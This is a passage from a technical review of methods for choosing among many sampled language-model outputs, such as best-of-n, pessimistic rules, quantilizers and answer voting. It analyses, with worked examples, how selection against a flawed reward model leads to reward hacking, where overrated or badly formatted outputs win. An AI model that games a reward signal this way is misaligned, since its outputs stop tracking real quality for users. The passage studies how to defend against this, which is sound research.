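The theory treats each output as a point in a space with many dimensions. True quality depends on some of these dimensions, which the reward model weights correctly. The reward model also gives weight to other dimensions that don't affect quality and along which the predictor's training examples don't vary. The predictor therefore learns nothing about these other dimensions, and its error on a new output is roughly proportional to how far the output lies along them.

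If all positions are normally distributed, plain best-of-n achieves this share of the best possible quality:

1 / √(1 + error variance / true variance)

This share is the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.84, it is 92 percent, the figure for the sixteen-output pool. The share is the same at every n, so the absolute loss keeps growing as the best available output improves. Yu and colleagues prove that Caution's average loss stays below a limit that doesn't depend on n, so its share approaches 100 percent as n grows.

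The proof is weaker evidence about reward hacking than it seems. With the normal errors it assumes, plain best-of-n never gets worse as n grows, so there is no decline for Caution to prevent. The limit is also loose. With a reliability of 0.84 and a single irrelevant dimension, it falls below the loss from plain best-of-n only after about 40,000 outputs. Caution may do better than its limit with far fewer outputs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Yu and colleagues describe the setting as simplified.

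### Results on three sets of problems

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and mainly one reward model, from the OpenAssistant project. The predictor learned from answers to GSM8K's grade-school maths problems only. The researchers then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, with n from 1 to 512. In each cell of the table, the first number is the best accuracy at any n and the second is the accuracy at n = 512, both in percent:

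| Problems | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On GSM8K, Caution was 9.6 percentage points better than the reward model alone at n = 512, and 3.3 points better when each used its best n. Yu and colleagues emphasise a gain of 15.5 percent, but this is the relative gain from the reward model's worst result to Caution's best. They also write that accuracy keeps rising with n, although in their table it falls from 82.6 to 81.1 percent.

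On the two harder sets, the penalty alone did best, which means ignoring the reward and returning the most typical output. These results seem to reflect the reward model's weakness more than any strength of the combination. On BigBench-Hard, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 512 was right less than 2 percent of the time. A margin of error can't fix a score that inaccurate, and a developer would do better to drop the score.

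Part of the gain on GSM8K probably comes from formatting. The prompt told the language model to put its final number after a special marker. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, had a wrong result and lacked the marker. Caution moved it to 996th place. In another, Caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out badly formatted answers, but they don't compare Caution with a one-line check for the marker, which would also filter them out.

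They do compare it with other ways of softening best-of-n, including the method known as InferenceTimePessimism, and report that Caution resisted the decline better. They also varied its parts:

- **The target.** When the predictor had to match a random network instead of the reward model's inner layer, accuracy at n = 512 reached at most 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 for Caution.
- **The predictor.** Larger predictors matched the reward model more closely but selected worse answers. A predictor that is also accurate on strange text can't reveal that the text is strange.
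- **The weight.** Accuracy was highest when the penalty had a weight of 0.6 to 0.8.

In the last comparison, a weight of 1 means using the penalty alone, so the weight must be the penalty's share of the total, with the reward getting the rest. At 0.8, the penalty counts four times as much as the reward. The paper's appendix gives the main setting as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, and the main results match 0.8. Anyone who repeats the experiment should tune the weight on labeled answers, though this gives up some of the advantage of a method that needs no labels.

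### Testing the margins themselves

Better selection is only indirect evidence that the margins are right. *RewardUQ* (2026) tests the margins directly, using reward models that return an interval for each output. It compares four methods: an ensemble of small output layers, an ensemble of lightweight add-ons to the whole model, randomly switching off parts of the network, and a statistical formula for the uncertainty of a single output layer. The researchers trained the models on up to about 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench.

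A prediction counts as confident in this test when the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. This is stricter than using a band, because with an SEM of 4, two 95 percent intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 15.7 points, while the 95 percent band is 11.1 points wide.

The formula for a single layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of output layers beat it on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the underlying model unchanged did much better when that model had already learned to score text. Larger models gave diminishing returns, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

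All four methods had small calibration errors, meaning that the predicted chances of preference roughly matched the actual shares. For the intervals, the test counts an error only when the actual share falls outside the predicted range, so a very wide interval always passes. *RewardUQ* also pools pairs from many prompts. Margins that are wider for harder prompts but the same for every answer to a given prompt can look accurate in the pooled data, but they don't change how those answers rank. Landesberg found the same gap between pooled and within-prompt results for the scores themselves.

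Best-of-n adds a further problem because the winner is not a typical output. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a range of possible rewards and adjusts the range using held-out examples. During training, the method gives less influence to outputs with wide ranges. The guarantee behind the ranges assumes that new outputs resemble the held-out ones, so it does not cover an output chosen for scoring highest out of sixteen.

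If 95 percent intervals are exactly right for ordinary outputs, with independent errors and half the misses in each direction, each output has a 2.5 percent chance of being worse than the bottom of its interval. In a pool of sixteen, the chance that at least one output is that badly overrated is 33 percent, and such outputs are more likely than others to win. To check whether the intervals hold for winning outputs, a developer would have to grade the winners of many pools and count how often their true quality falls below the interval.

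## Pessimistic selection against a well-chosen n

A developer who can't estimate a margin of error for each output can still limit the damage from an unreliable reward model, either by generating fewer outputs or by generating many and not always returning the one with the highest score. Two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions about whether the second approach is worthwhile. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can fall short of the best possible guarantee whatever n a developer picks, and they propose a more cautious rule. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with the right n has nearly the best guarantee possible.

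Both results can be true because the papers measure success differently. In experiments, pessimistic selection rules clearly beat best-of-n when n is far too high, but nobody has shown a clear gain over a well-chosen n.

### Coverage and squared error

Huang and colleagues assume that the reward model has a small average squared error, ε², on ordinary outputs. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, every score could be off by 0.01, or one output in 10,000 could be off by a full point while the rest are exact. A developer who knows only ε can't tell these cases apart.

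The paper compares each selection rule with a target, an imaginary language model that writes better outputs. Selection can match the target only if the real language model sometimes writes such outputs too. Coverage measures how rarely it does:

coverage = average of (target's chance of writing y) / (language model's chance of writing y), over the target's outputs y

Suppose the language model is right 5 percent of the time, and the target produces the same right answers but no wrong ones. Each right answer is then 20 times as likely to come from the target as from the model, so coverage is 20.

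Best-of-n can fall short of the target for two reasons. The pool may contain nothing good enough, a risk that shrinks roughly as coverage/n, or the reward model may pick an overrated output, a risk that grows as √n × ε. Best-of-n is at most n times as likely as a single draw to return any given output, so it can raise the average squared error at most n-fold, and the root-mean-square error at most √n-fold.

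If coverage is 20 and ε is 0.01, the two terms add up to 0.24 at the best n, which is about 250, ignoring constants and logarithms. At n = 10,000, the second term alone is 1, which is the full range of the quality scale.

Huang and colleagues show that losses like these can occur. For every n, they construct a case where best-of-n falls short by about ε^(2/3), although the best possible guarantee shrinks in proportion to ε. But the bad case can differ for each n, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a developer with marked answers could find an n that works well on the actual task.

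### How InferenceTimePessimism selects

The proposed replacement, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each output a weight, which is the number of times likelier the rule makes it than an ordinary draw does. The weights maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × ½ × average of (weight − 1)²

The second term is a chi-squared penalty with strength β. Huang and colleagues chose this penalty because the average error of the returned output can't exceed ε times the square root of the average squared weight. The average squared weight is 8.3 for best-of-16 and 4 for a random pick from the top quarter.

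Raising an output's weight slightly gains its reward and costs β × (weight − 1). At the optimum, the gain minus the cost is the same for every output that has any chance of selection. The weights therefore follow a straight line:

weight = (reward − cutoff) / β, or 0 if the reward is below the cutoff

The system then works as follows:

1. Generate n outputs and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the cutoff that makes the average weight 1.
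3. Go through the outputs one by one, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible, and return the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, return an ordinary draw. In the experiments, the system returned the top scorer instead.

Unlike Caution, this method has no error estimate for individual outputs, so two outputs with the same score are equally likely to be chosen. It is pessimistic in that it spreads the choice over more outputs.

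With the best β, the guarantee matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. In the example, its three terms add up to 0.13, compared with 0.24 for best-of-n. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds however large n becomes. Quality can still decline as n grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

Best-of-n has a better guarantee when the target raises the probability of all its outputs by the same factor, as in the example with right and wrong answers. The shortfall is then about 0.11 when n is about 90, slightly less than for InferenceTimePessimism. The theory therefore predicts little difference between the two rules on problems with a single correct answer, which Huang and colleagues mostly used in their experiments.

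### A tuned penalty against 8,192 outputs

The researchers generated about 20,000 answers to each problem in GSM8K, in MATH and in the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used several small language models and four reward models. The table shows some results for one language model, Mistral-7B, as changes in accuracy relative to a single ordinary answer:

| Problems and reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
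|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OpenAssistant | +4% | −12% |
| GSM8K, ArmoRM | +53% | +64% |
| MATH, OpenAssistant | +10% | −20% |
| MATH, ArmoRM | +91% | +102% |

InferenceTimePessimism had higher accuracy than best-of-n in 28 of the 44 combinations and lower accuracy in 15, with one tie. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. With OpenAssistant's reward model, the smallest of the four, InferenceTimePessimism did at least as well as best-of-n in all 11 combinations. With ArmoRM, the largest, best-of-n did better on GSM8K for all four language models.

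This comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They report in the appendix that the two methods perform similarly when n is properly tuned. They also tried open-ended questions, where the theory predicts a larger advantage for pessimism, but with only 128 prompts and five repetitions the results were too noisy to separate the two.

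### Counting wins instead of quality

Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the chance that the returned output is better than an ordinary one, with a tie counting as half. They measure the reward model's error by e, the share of pairs of ordinary outputs that it misorders. This error measure suits reward models because they are trained on comparisons and their scale is arbitrary. Doubling every reward changes the squared error but not the order of any pair.

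They replace coverage with the share of the target's probability that is removed by capping each output at M times its probability under the language model. This share can be called the excess at M. For the target that is 20 times as likely as the language model to write each right answer, the excess is one half at M = 10 and zero at M = 20.

Up to a constant, best-of-n's win rate falls short of the target's by at most:

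n × e × log(1/e) + excess at n / log(1/e)

Every selection rule has cases where the shortfall is at least about M × e plus the excess at M, for the M that minimizes this sum. The two expressions differ only by a logarithm, so with a suitable n, no other rule can have a much better guarantee.

The conclusion changes because a win rate doesn't account for the size of a loss. Suppose one rule always returns an output worth 70 points that beats 90 percent of ordinary outputs. A second rule usually returns one worth 75 that beats 95 percent, but 1 percent of the time it returns one worth −1,000. The second rule has the higher win rate, 94 percent against 90, but its average quality is only 64. Huang and colleagues constructed their cases against best-of-n using rare outputs that greatly affect average quality but hardly affect the win rate.

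Win rate is a reasonable measure for email drafts, but average quality is better for an agent that can delete a database. Sriraman and Block prove that their assumptions give no general guarantee about average quality.

Their bound is also too loose to help choose n. In the sixteen-output pool, the scorer misorders about 13 percent of pairs, so the first term is about 4.3 at n = 16, but a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. The bound is even looser on right-or-wrong tasks, because ranking one of two equally good answers above the other counts as half a mistake. If half the answers are right, even a reward model that puts every right answer above every wrong one has an e of 0.25.

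### The penalised version is a lottery

Best-of-n can still get worse under this measure as n grows, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that maximises the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is the excess at M multiplied by the largest possible reward. Making an output more than M times as likely as it is in an ordinary draw never increases this objective, because the penalty on the extra probability is at least as large as any reward it could gain.

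The paper's first lemma shows that, under that limit, the solution is an ordinary draw from the outputs in the top 1/M of scores. To apply it, a system generates N outputs and picks one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. The variant is therefore a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although the paper doesn't cite Taylor's proposal. With 16 outputs and M = 4, it draws from the top four, as before. If N is no larger than M, it is the same as best-of-n.

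What the paper adds to the case for quantilizers is a guarantee on win rate:

excess at M + M × e + 1/N, up to a constant

Here N appears only in the last term, so generating more outputs can only improve the guarantee. Sriraman and Block also construct cases where the chi-squared penalty does far worse than theirs by win rate. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure any gain over tuned best-of-n. They note that M still needs tuning and expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method where developers don't need this protection against a large N.

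### Softer choices and a random n

Softened best-of-n generates n outputs and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to e^(reward / temperature). At a very low temperature it always picks the highest-scoring output, and at a very high one it picks at random. The developer has to set both n and the temperature.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, μ. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more output than that number, and returns the output with the highest score. The result is almost identical to that of the ideal softened rule, which gets the highest average score for a given KL divergence from ordinary draws.

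However, ordinary best-of-n is very close to that ideal. With μ at 15, the system generates 16 outputs on average, and the winner's average score quantile is 0.938. Best-of-n reaches the same quantile with about 15 outputs and a KL divergence of 1.779 instead of 1.777. The difference is somewhat larger for small pools, but still seems too small to benefit a user.

HedgeTune, from the same paper, is a way to choose n, μ or the temperature. It needs a sample of outputs with both reward-model scores and true quality. It converts the scores to quantiles and then finds the setting where average quality stops rising. For best-of-n, this is the n that solves:

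∫₀¹ Q(u) × (1 + n × ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

The left side is the slope of V(n), the average quality of best-of-n. In the example where quality rises steadily with the score but drops to 0.2 in the top 2 percent, HedgeTune would choose n = 5, with an average quality of 0.77, compared with 0.68 at n = 16.

The paper tests these methods on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with scores altered so that the top few percent are ranked in reverse order of quality. When this affected the top 5 percent, softened best-of-n with the best temperature had about 10 percent more true reward than plain best-of-n from about n = 50 onward, but those values of n were already too high for plain best-of-n. In a second test, with reward models trained on partly mislabelled comparisons, softened best-of-n reached the peak true reward without declining at higher n. If a reward model was wrong throughout, the best setting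 was to ignore it. The paper gives no figure for an advantage over plain best-of-n at its best n.

### Reading the top scores

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautious the selection is for each prompt, based on the scores. The method rescales rewards to run from 0 to 1, then uses the Hill estimator, a standard statistic, to measure how closely the best scores crowd toward 1. If many outputs score near the maximum, the method spreads its choice widely. If high scores are rare, it behaves more like softened best-of-n. Hsu and colleagues call the crowded case "heavy-tailed", by which they mean the scores, not the errors.

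In detail, the estimator takes the top K scores, divides the next score's distance from 1 by each of their distances from 1, and averages the logarithms of these ratios to give κ. The method then computes:

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)

weight = (1 + (α − 1) × reward / temperature)^(1/(α − 1))

The developer must know the maximum reward and choose K, the temperature and the pivot κ₀. Hsu and colleagues set K to the square root of n and, in most experiments, κ₀ to the median κ over all prompts.

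At α = 2, the weight formula should give the same weights as InferenceTimePessimism, but it lacks the cutoff. Poor outputs therefore keep a real chance of selection, and the chances depend on where the developer sets the reward scale's arbitrary zero. Hsu and colleagues found that pessimistic selection stopped improving early in their experiments. They define it without the cutoff, which may explain part of this result.

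They tested three language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 outputs per prompt. They report that Best-of-Tails was more accurate than the pessimistic rule and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n. They present their main results as curves, without a number for the gain over best-of-n at its best n. They warn that the Hill estimator can be very noisy with fewer than 50 outputs.

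A more basic doubt is whether the risk of reward hacking can be inferred from the scores alone, as the method requires. Gui and colleagues used a different measure of the spread of the top scores to predict where a cap on n would help, and it did worse than guessing.

### Four outputs under different rules

Suppose four outputs score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The temperature and β are both 0.2, and M is 2. For Best-of-Tails, K is 2, so κ is the average of ln(0.4/0.1) and ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.84. If κ₀ is also 0.84, α is 1.5. For InferenceTimePessimism, the table shows the distribution that the rule aims for:

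| Rule | Chance of 0.9 | Chance of 0.7 | Chance of 0.6 | Chance of 0.2 | Average quality if all scores are right | Average quality if the top output is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Best-of-n | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Softened best-of-n | 62% | 23% | 14% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | 54% | 29% | 17% | 0% | 0.79 | 0.30 |
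| Random pick from the top half | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Best-of-Tails | 40% | 28% | 23% | 8% | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Best-of-Poisson would also return the first output from this pool, because it randomises only how many outputs the system generates. The figures would change with other settings, so they don't rank the rules in general. They do show why picking at random from the top half, with equal chances, works well when only the very highest scores are suspect. This rule has the same average as softened best-of-n if the scores are right, and loses less if the top output is bad.

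The example with the overrated top 2 percent allows a fairer comparison, because each rule can have its best setting. For this calculation, an output's score equals its quantile. Apart from best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, the rules have an unlimited supply of outputs:

| Rule | Best average quality |
|---|---|
| Softened best-of-n | 0.756 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 0.758 |
| Best-of-n, with n = 5 | 0.766 |
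| InferenceTimePessimism | 0.780 |
| Random pick from the top 26 percent | 0.794 |

The lottery gains only 0.028 over tuned best-of-n, even though the defect here favors it. A random pick from the top four of 16 outputs averages 0.785, which is most of that gain, but it needs 11 more outputs than best-of-5. If the reward model had no defect, best-of-16 would average 0.88 and the same lottery only 0.84.

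### Tuning without the missing labels

Each of these rules has a setting that depends on how wrong the reward model is. The ideal β depends on ε and coverage, the ideal M depends on e and the excess, and HedgeTune needs true quality scores. Developers with plenty of marked answers could have used them to train a better reward model.

But choosing one setting takes far fewer labels than training a reward model. Suppose exactly one of n = 16 and n = 256 gives the right answer on 20 percent of prompts, and n = 16 is right 5 percentage points more often overall. With about 320 labeled prompts, the standard error of that difference is 2.5 points, so the developer would probably detect it. Gao and colleagues needed about 2,000 comparisons before their reward models did much better than chance. A developer who has collected that many can set some aside for choosing n.

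Detecting a 1-point difference with the same confidence would take about 8,000 prompts. A developer can therefore use a small labelled set to avoid a very bad n, but not to tell whether InferenceTimePessimism is slightly better than best-of-n. For most developers with a few hundred labels, the sensible choice is to tune n and skip the more complicated rules.

The calibration also depends on where the labels come from. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* suggests using an LLM judge or a stronger, more expensive reward model for a one-time calibration. If that judge gives high scores to the same polished but wrong answers as the cheaper model, the calibrated n will be too high. The calibration may also stop working when the language model changes, since Gui and colleagues found that the same reward model could help with one language model's programs and hurt with another's.

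Even with good labels, people usually choose one setting for all prompts, whereas both theoretical papers analyse one prompt at a time. The best n for an easy question may be far too high for a hard one. The same is true of β and M, so this doesn't favour either approach. Best-of-Tails adapts to each prompt, but without any evidence of where the reward model is wrong.

Penalised rules have an advantage when n might change after tuning, for example because computing gets cheaper. In the example with the overrated top 2 percent, increasing n from 16 to 1,024 lowers best-of-n's average quality from 0.68 to 0.20. For a random pick from the top quarter, the average rises slightly, from 0.785 to 0.794.

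A developer with no labels can still set M by deciding how much extra harm to tolerate, because a quantilizer's limit on harm holds no matter how wrong the scores are.

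## Using agreement between outputs as a second signal

If a language model solves a maths problem sixteen times and nine of the solutions give 36 as the final answer, that agreement is evidence for 36, regardless of the scores. Counting answers takes almost no extra compute because the system has already generated the outputs. The simplest rule, majority voting (also known as self-consistency), ignores the scores and returns the most common final answer.

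Two methods from 2025 use both how often an answer appears and how well it scores. Majority of the Bests runs best-of-n on many random samples from the candidate pool and returns the answer that wins most often. Best-of-Majority discards rare answers, then picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. Both have mostly beaten best-of-n and majority voting on problems with short answers, but neither helps with essays.

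### Eight solutions to one problem

Suppose a reward model with an SEM of 4 points scores eight solutions to a maths problem:

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 93 | 1 | 93 |
| 36 | 90, 88, 85 | 3 | 263 |
| 50 | 74, 71, 70, 66 | 4 | 281 |

Best-of-n returns 42 and majority voting returns 50. The answer 36 seems more likely to be correct than either, because its best solution scores only 3 points below the top-scoring one and two other high-scoring solutions also reach 36.

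One way to use both signals is to add up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer, which *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) calls verifier-weighted majority voting. Here it returns 50. But the result depends on the zero point of the reward, which is arbitrary. If the developer subtracts 60 from every score, the sums become 33, 83 and 41, and 36 wins. Subtracting 86 instead gives 7, 5 and −63, and 42 wins. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) similarly object in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that summing is sensitive to the scale of the scores.

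### Majority of the Bests

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, start from the fact that best-of-n is partly a matter of luck. On one exam question in their data, a single output was right 30 percent of the time, and best-of-n stayed below 80 percent however many outputs it used. If the right answer is the most likely winner, a system that could run best-of-n many times and count the winners would almost always find it. Generating a new pool for every run would be expensive, so their method reuses one pool:

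1. Generate N outputs, score them and extract the final answers.
2. Draw m outputs from the pool at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and record the answer of the highest scorer.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times and return the answer that wins most often.

A formula can replace the repetition. If k is an output's position counted from the lowest score, its chance of winning a sample is:

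(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m

The output wins when all m draws come from the lowest k outputs but not all of them come from the lowest k − 1. Adding up these chances for each answer in the pool of eight gives:

| m | 42 | 36 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 38% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 52% | 25% |
| 4 | 41% | 52% | 6% |
| 8 | 66% | 34% | under 1% |

When m is 1, the rule is majority voting. When m equals N and the pool is large, the top output appears in about 63 percent of the samples and wins every one it appears in, so the rule returns the same answer as best-of-n. Rakhsha and colleagues recommend setting m to the square root of N, rounded down, which is 2 for this pool. They also offer an automatic method that tries a series of values and picks the one where the results change least from one value to the next. Both came close to the best m in their tests.

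The formula uses only the order of the scores, so neither the arbitrary zero point nor the size of the lead matters. If the reward model gave 42 a score of 930 instead of 93, the table would stay the same. This is useful when the reward model badly overrates an output, but it also means ignoring a large lead that may be real. With 128 outputs and m at 11, a lone top scorer gets only 8 percent of the wins, and the eight highest scorers together get about half. The rule is then close to the vote among the top few solutions that Cobbe and colleagues tried in 2021.

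Majority of the Bests depends on the right answer being the most likely winner of best-of-n. Rakhsha and colleagues calculate its accuracy for a true-or-false question with an unlimited number of outputs. The reward is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, plus an error from an exponential distribution. Suppose the language model is right 30 percent of the time. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-n is right 54 percent of the time and Majority of the Bests is always right. If the standard deviation is 2, best-of-n is right 41 percent of the time and Majority of the Bests is always wrong. Majority voting is wrong in both cases.

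### Results with 128 outputs

Rakhsha and colleagues tested three small language models and two reward models on five sets of questions, which gives 30 combinations. The automatic version of their method was more accurate than best-of-n in 23 of them, equal in two and less accurate in five, by at most 0.9 percentage points. It beat majority voting in all 30. These four combinations show how much the results varied, with accuracy in percent and standard errors of about one point:

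| Questions, language model and reward model | Best-of-128 | Majority voting | Sum of rewards | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Chemistry, Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 56.6 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 58.1 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 84.2 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B, GRM | 78.1 | 75.8 | 36.4 | 78.5 |

The first row has the largest gain over best-of-n, 11.3 points, but majority voting achieves 9 of those points without a reward model. The second row is better evidence for the method, because voting alone does badly there and the combination still does slightly better than best-of-n. Majority of the Bests is a fairly safe choice for a developer who doesn't know which signal is stronger on a new task.

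Summing rewards probably does so badly in the last row because of where the reward scale puts zero. If most rewards are negative, an extra vote usually lowers an answer's total. With a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, summing beat Majority of the Bests in five of 15 combinations, so it can work well when the scale suits it.

All the rules in these tables used 128 outputs, and best-of-n might do better with fewer. But voting here turns a 60 percent chance of returning the right answer into near certainty, and tuning n can't do that.

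### Best-of-Majority

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, use frequency as a filter. Their method can return up to k answers and succeeds if any of them is right:

1. Generate N outputs and group them by final answer, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the outputs is below a threshold α.
3. Give each remaining answer the average reward of its outputs, and return the k answers with the highest averages.

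In the pool of eight, a threshold of one quarter removes 42. The average scores are 87.7 for 36 and 70.3 for 50, so the system returns 36. It would return 42 if the threshold were one tenth, and 50, the only answer left, if the threshold were two fifths.

The filter is used because a reward model with a small average error can't be very wrong about a common answer. Let ε² again be the average squared error over ordinary outputs. An answer that makes up a share s of the outputs contributes s times its squared error to that average, so its error is at most ε/√s. If ε is 0.01 and quality ranges from 0 to 1, the error is at most 0.1 for an answer that makes up 1 percent of outputs, but it can be much larger for a rarer answer.

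Di and colleagues assume there is one best answer and set α to three quarters of the language model's chance of giving it. With enough outputs, the method then falls short of the best answer by at most ε × √(coverage/k), up to constants and logarithms, plus the reward model's error on the best answer itself. Coverage is one divided by the language model's chance of giving the best answer. This limit doesn't grow with N, and no method can have a much better one. When only one answer is returned, however, best-of-n with a well-chosen n has nearly the same guarantee, so the theoretical advantage is again protection against setting n too high.

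The developer also has to choose the threshold α, and the best value depends on how often the language model is right, which varies from problem to problem. If the right answer appears once in 1,000 outputs, a threshold of 0.5 percent will almost certainly remove it, even when the reward model would have given it the highest score.

The main experiments used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and a reward model for mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent when each rule returns one answer:

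| Rule | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.3 | 83.6 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.3% | 56.7 | 85.3 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.7% | 56.7 | 85.9 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 1.5% | 50.0 | 86.2 |
| Majority voting | 36.7 | 82.7 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so selection with the best threshold solved one more problem than best-of-n, and selection with the worst solved one fewer. The GSM8K percentages are consistent with a set of 341 problems, in which case the largest gain was nine problems. These differences are small, and the best threshold for one set was the worst for the other.

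The thresholds are very low. The main AIME runs used 500 solutions per problem, so a threshold of 0.3 percent only requires an answer to appear twice. Most of the benefit may come from removing answers that appear only once. When the rules could return ten answers on AIME, best-of-n solved 73.3 percent of the problems, but Best-of-Majority with the highest threshold solved 60.0 percent because the filter had removed some right answers.

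Best-of-n tended to get worse as the number of AIME solutions grew from 100 to 2,000. With 200 or more solutions, Best-of-Majority did better than both best-of-n and majority voting.

### A shortlist or a weighted sum

Frequency can also serve as a secondary criterion within a band, as San Francisco used conduct and experience. In the pool of eight, the 95 percent band of 11.1 points contains the solutions that scored 93, 90, 88 and 85. The most common answer among them is 36. A weighted sum that gives each answer its best score plus w points per vote also selects 36 for any w between 1.5 and 16.

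The shortlist and the sum can select different answers when a score is near the edge of the band. Suppose 42 appears once with a score of 93, and 36 appears nine times with a best score of 81. The shortlist ignores all nine votes for 36 because its best score falls outside the band. With 2 points per vote, the sum gives 36 a total of 99 and 42 a total of 95. Inside the band, the shortlist gives votes too much weight. An answer with four votes and a best score of 82 beats one with three votes and a best score of 93, because one extra vote outweighs 11 points.

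Best-of-Majority has the same weakness with the signals reversed. Once two answers pass the threshold, how often each appears no longer affects the choice, even if one appears three times and the other 300.

A calculation with two outputs shows how much information a shortlist loses. Suppose their true quality differs by one SED, so the score alone ranks them correctly 84 percent of the time. A second signal has independent errors and is either equally accurate or useless. The shortlist uses the second signal only when the scores fall within the band:

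| Rule | Correct if the second signal is as good as the score | Correct if the second signal is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 84% | 84% |
| Sum with equal weights | 92% | 76% |
| Sum with the second signal weighted ten times too heavily | 86% | 54% |
| Shortlist with a band of 1 SED | 90% | 74% |
| Shortlist with a 95 percent band | 87% | 58% |

The sum with equal weights beats both shortlists in both columns. A shortlist with a narrow band comes close and clearly beats a sum with badly wrong weights. It uses only the SED of the score and the order of the second signal, so the developer doesn't have to decide how many points a vote is worth. A developer with no labelled answers and two signals on unrelated scales has a good reason to use a narrow-band shortlist. The usual 95 percent band is too wide because it loses most of the benefit of a good second signal and offers little protection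 against a bad one.

Score-weighted voting, which adds up the scores of outputs that give the same answer, can fail if the weights are wrong. Di and colleagues prove that it can return a poor answer even when the reward model makes no errors. For example, if 5 percent of outputs give an answer worth 1 and 20 percent give an answer worth 0.5, the weighted votes are 0.05 and 0.10, so the worse answer wins. If the scorer is perfect, the selection should ignore how many outputs agree.

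A shortlist is also better than a plain sum when the second criterion is a separate aim that should matter only between near-equals. For example, a developer may want shorter answers, but not if they are wrong. With the earlier deduction of one point per 100 words, a solution that is 15 points worse can win by being 1,600 words shorter. A narrow band prevents this. Capping the brevity bonus in the sum at, say, 3 points also prevents it, without a sharp cutoff. Agreement, unlike brevity, is evidence about quality, so a large majority should be able to outweigh a moderate gap in scores.

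### The model's own confidence

Kang and colleagues use the language model's confidence in place of a reward model. At each step, the language model assigns a probability to each of the V tokens (words or parts of words) that could come next. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

self-certainty = −average of ln(V × p), over all possible tokens and all steps

With four possible tokens, equal probabilities give a value of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The system gets these numbers while it generates the output, with almost no extra computation.

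To combine confidence with voting, the researchers rank the N outputs by self-certainty and give the output at rank r this many votes:

(N − r + 1)^p

When p is 0, this is majority voting. When p is above 0, it is almost the same as Majority of the Bests with m = p + 1, except that it uses confidence instead of the reward.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, averaged over four problem sets and two pool sizes, was 47.9 percent with the first usable answer, 52.7 percent with the most confident answer and 56.2 percent with majority voting. The best single combination of confidence and voting reached 56.5 percent, so confidence adds very little to voting. Choosing the answer whose outputs had the highest average confidence scored only 32.9 percent on MATH at 64 outputs, against 63.4 percent for majority voting. An average ignores how many outputs gave an answer, so one confident output can win. Best-of-Majority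 also averages scores within each answer, which makes its frequency filter essential.

Confidence is more useful when outputs have no common answers to count. On code-generation problems, picking the program with the highest confidence beat the standard method of always taking the most probable next token, and the advantage grew with the number of programs to choose from.

### Answers in different words and shared mistakes

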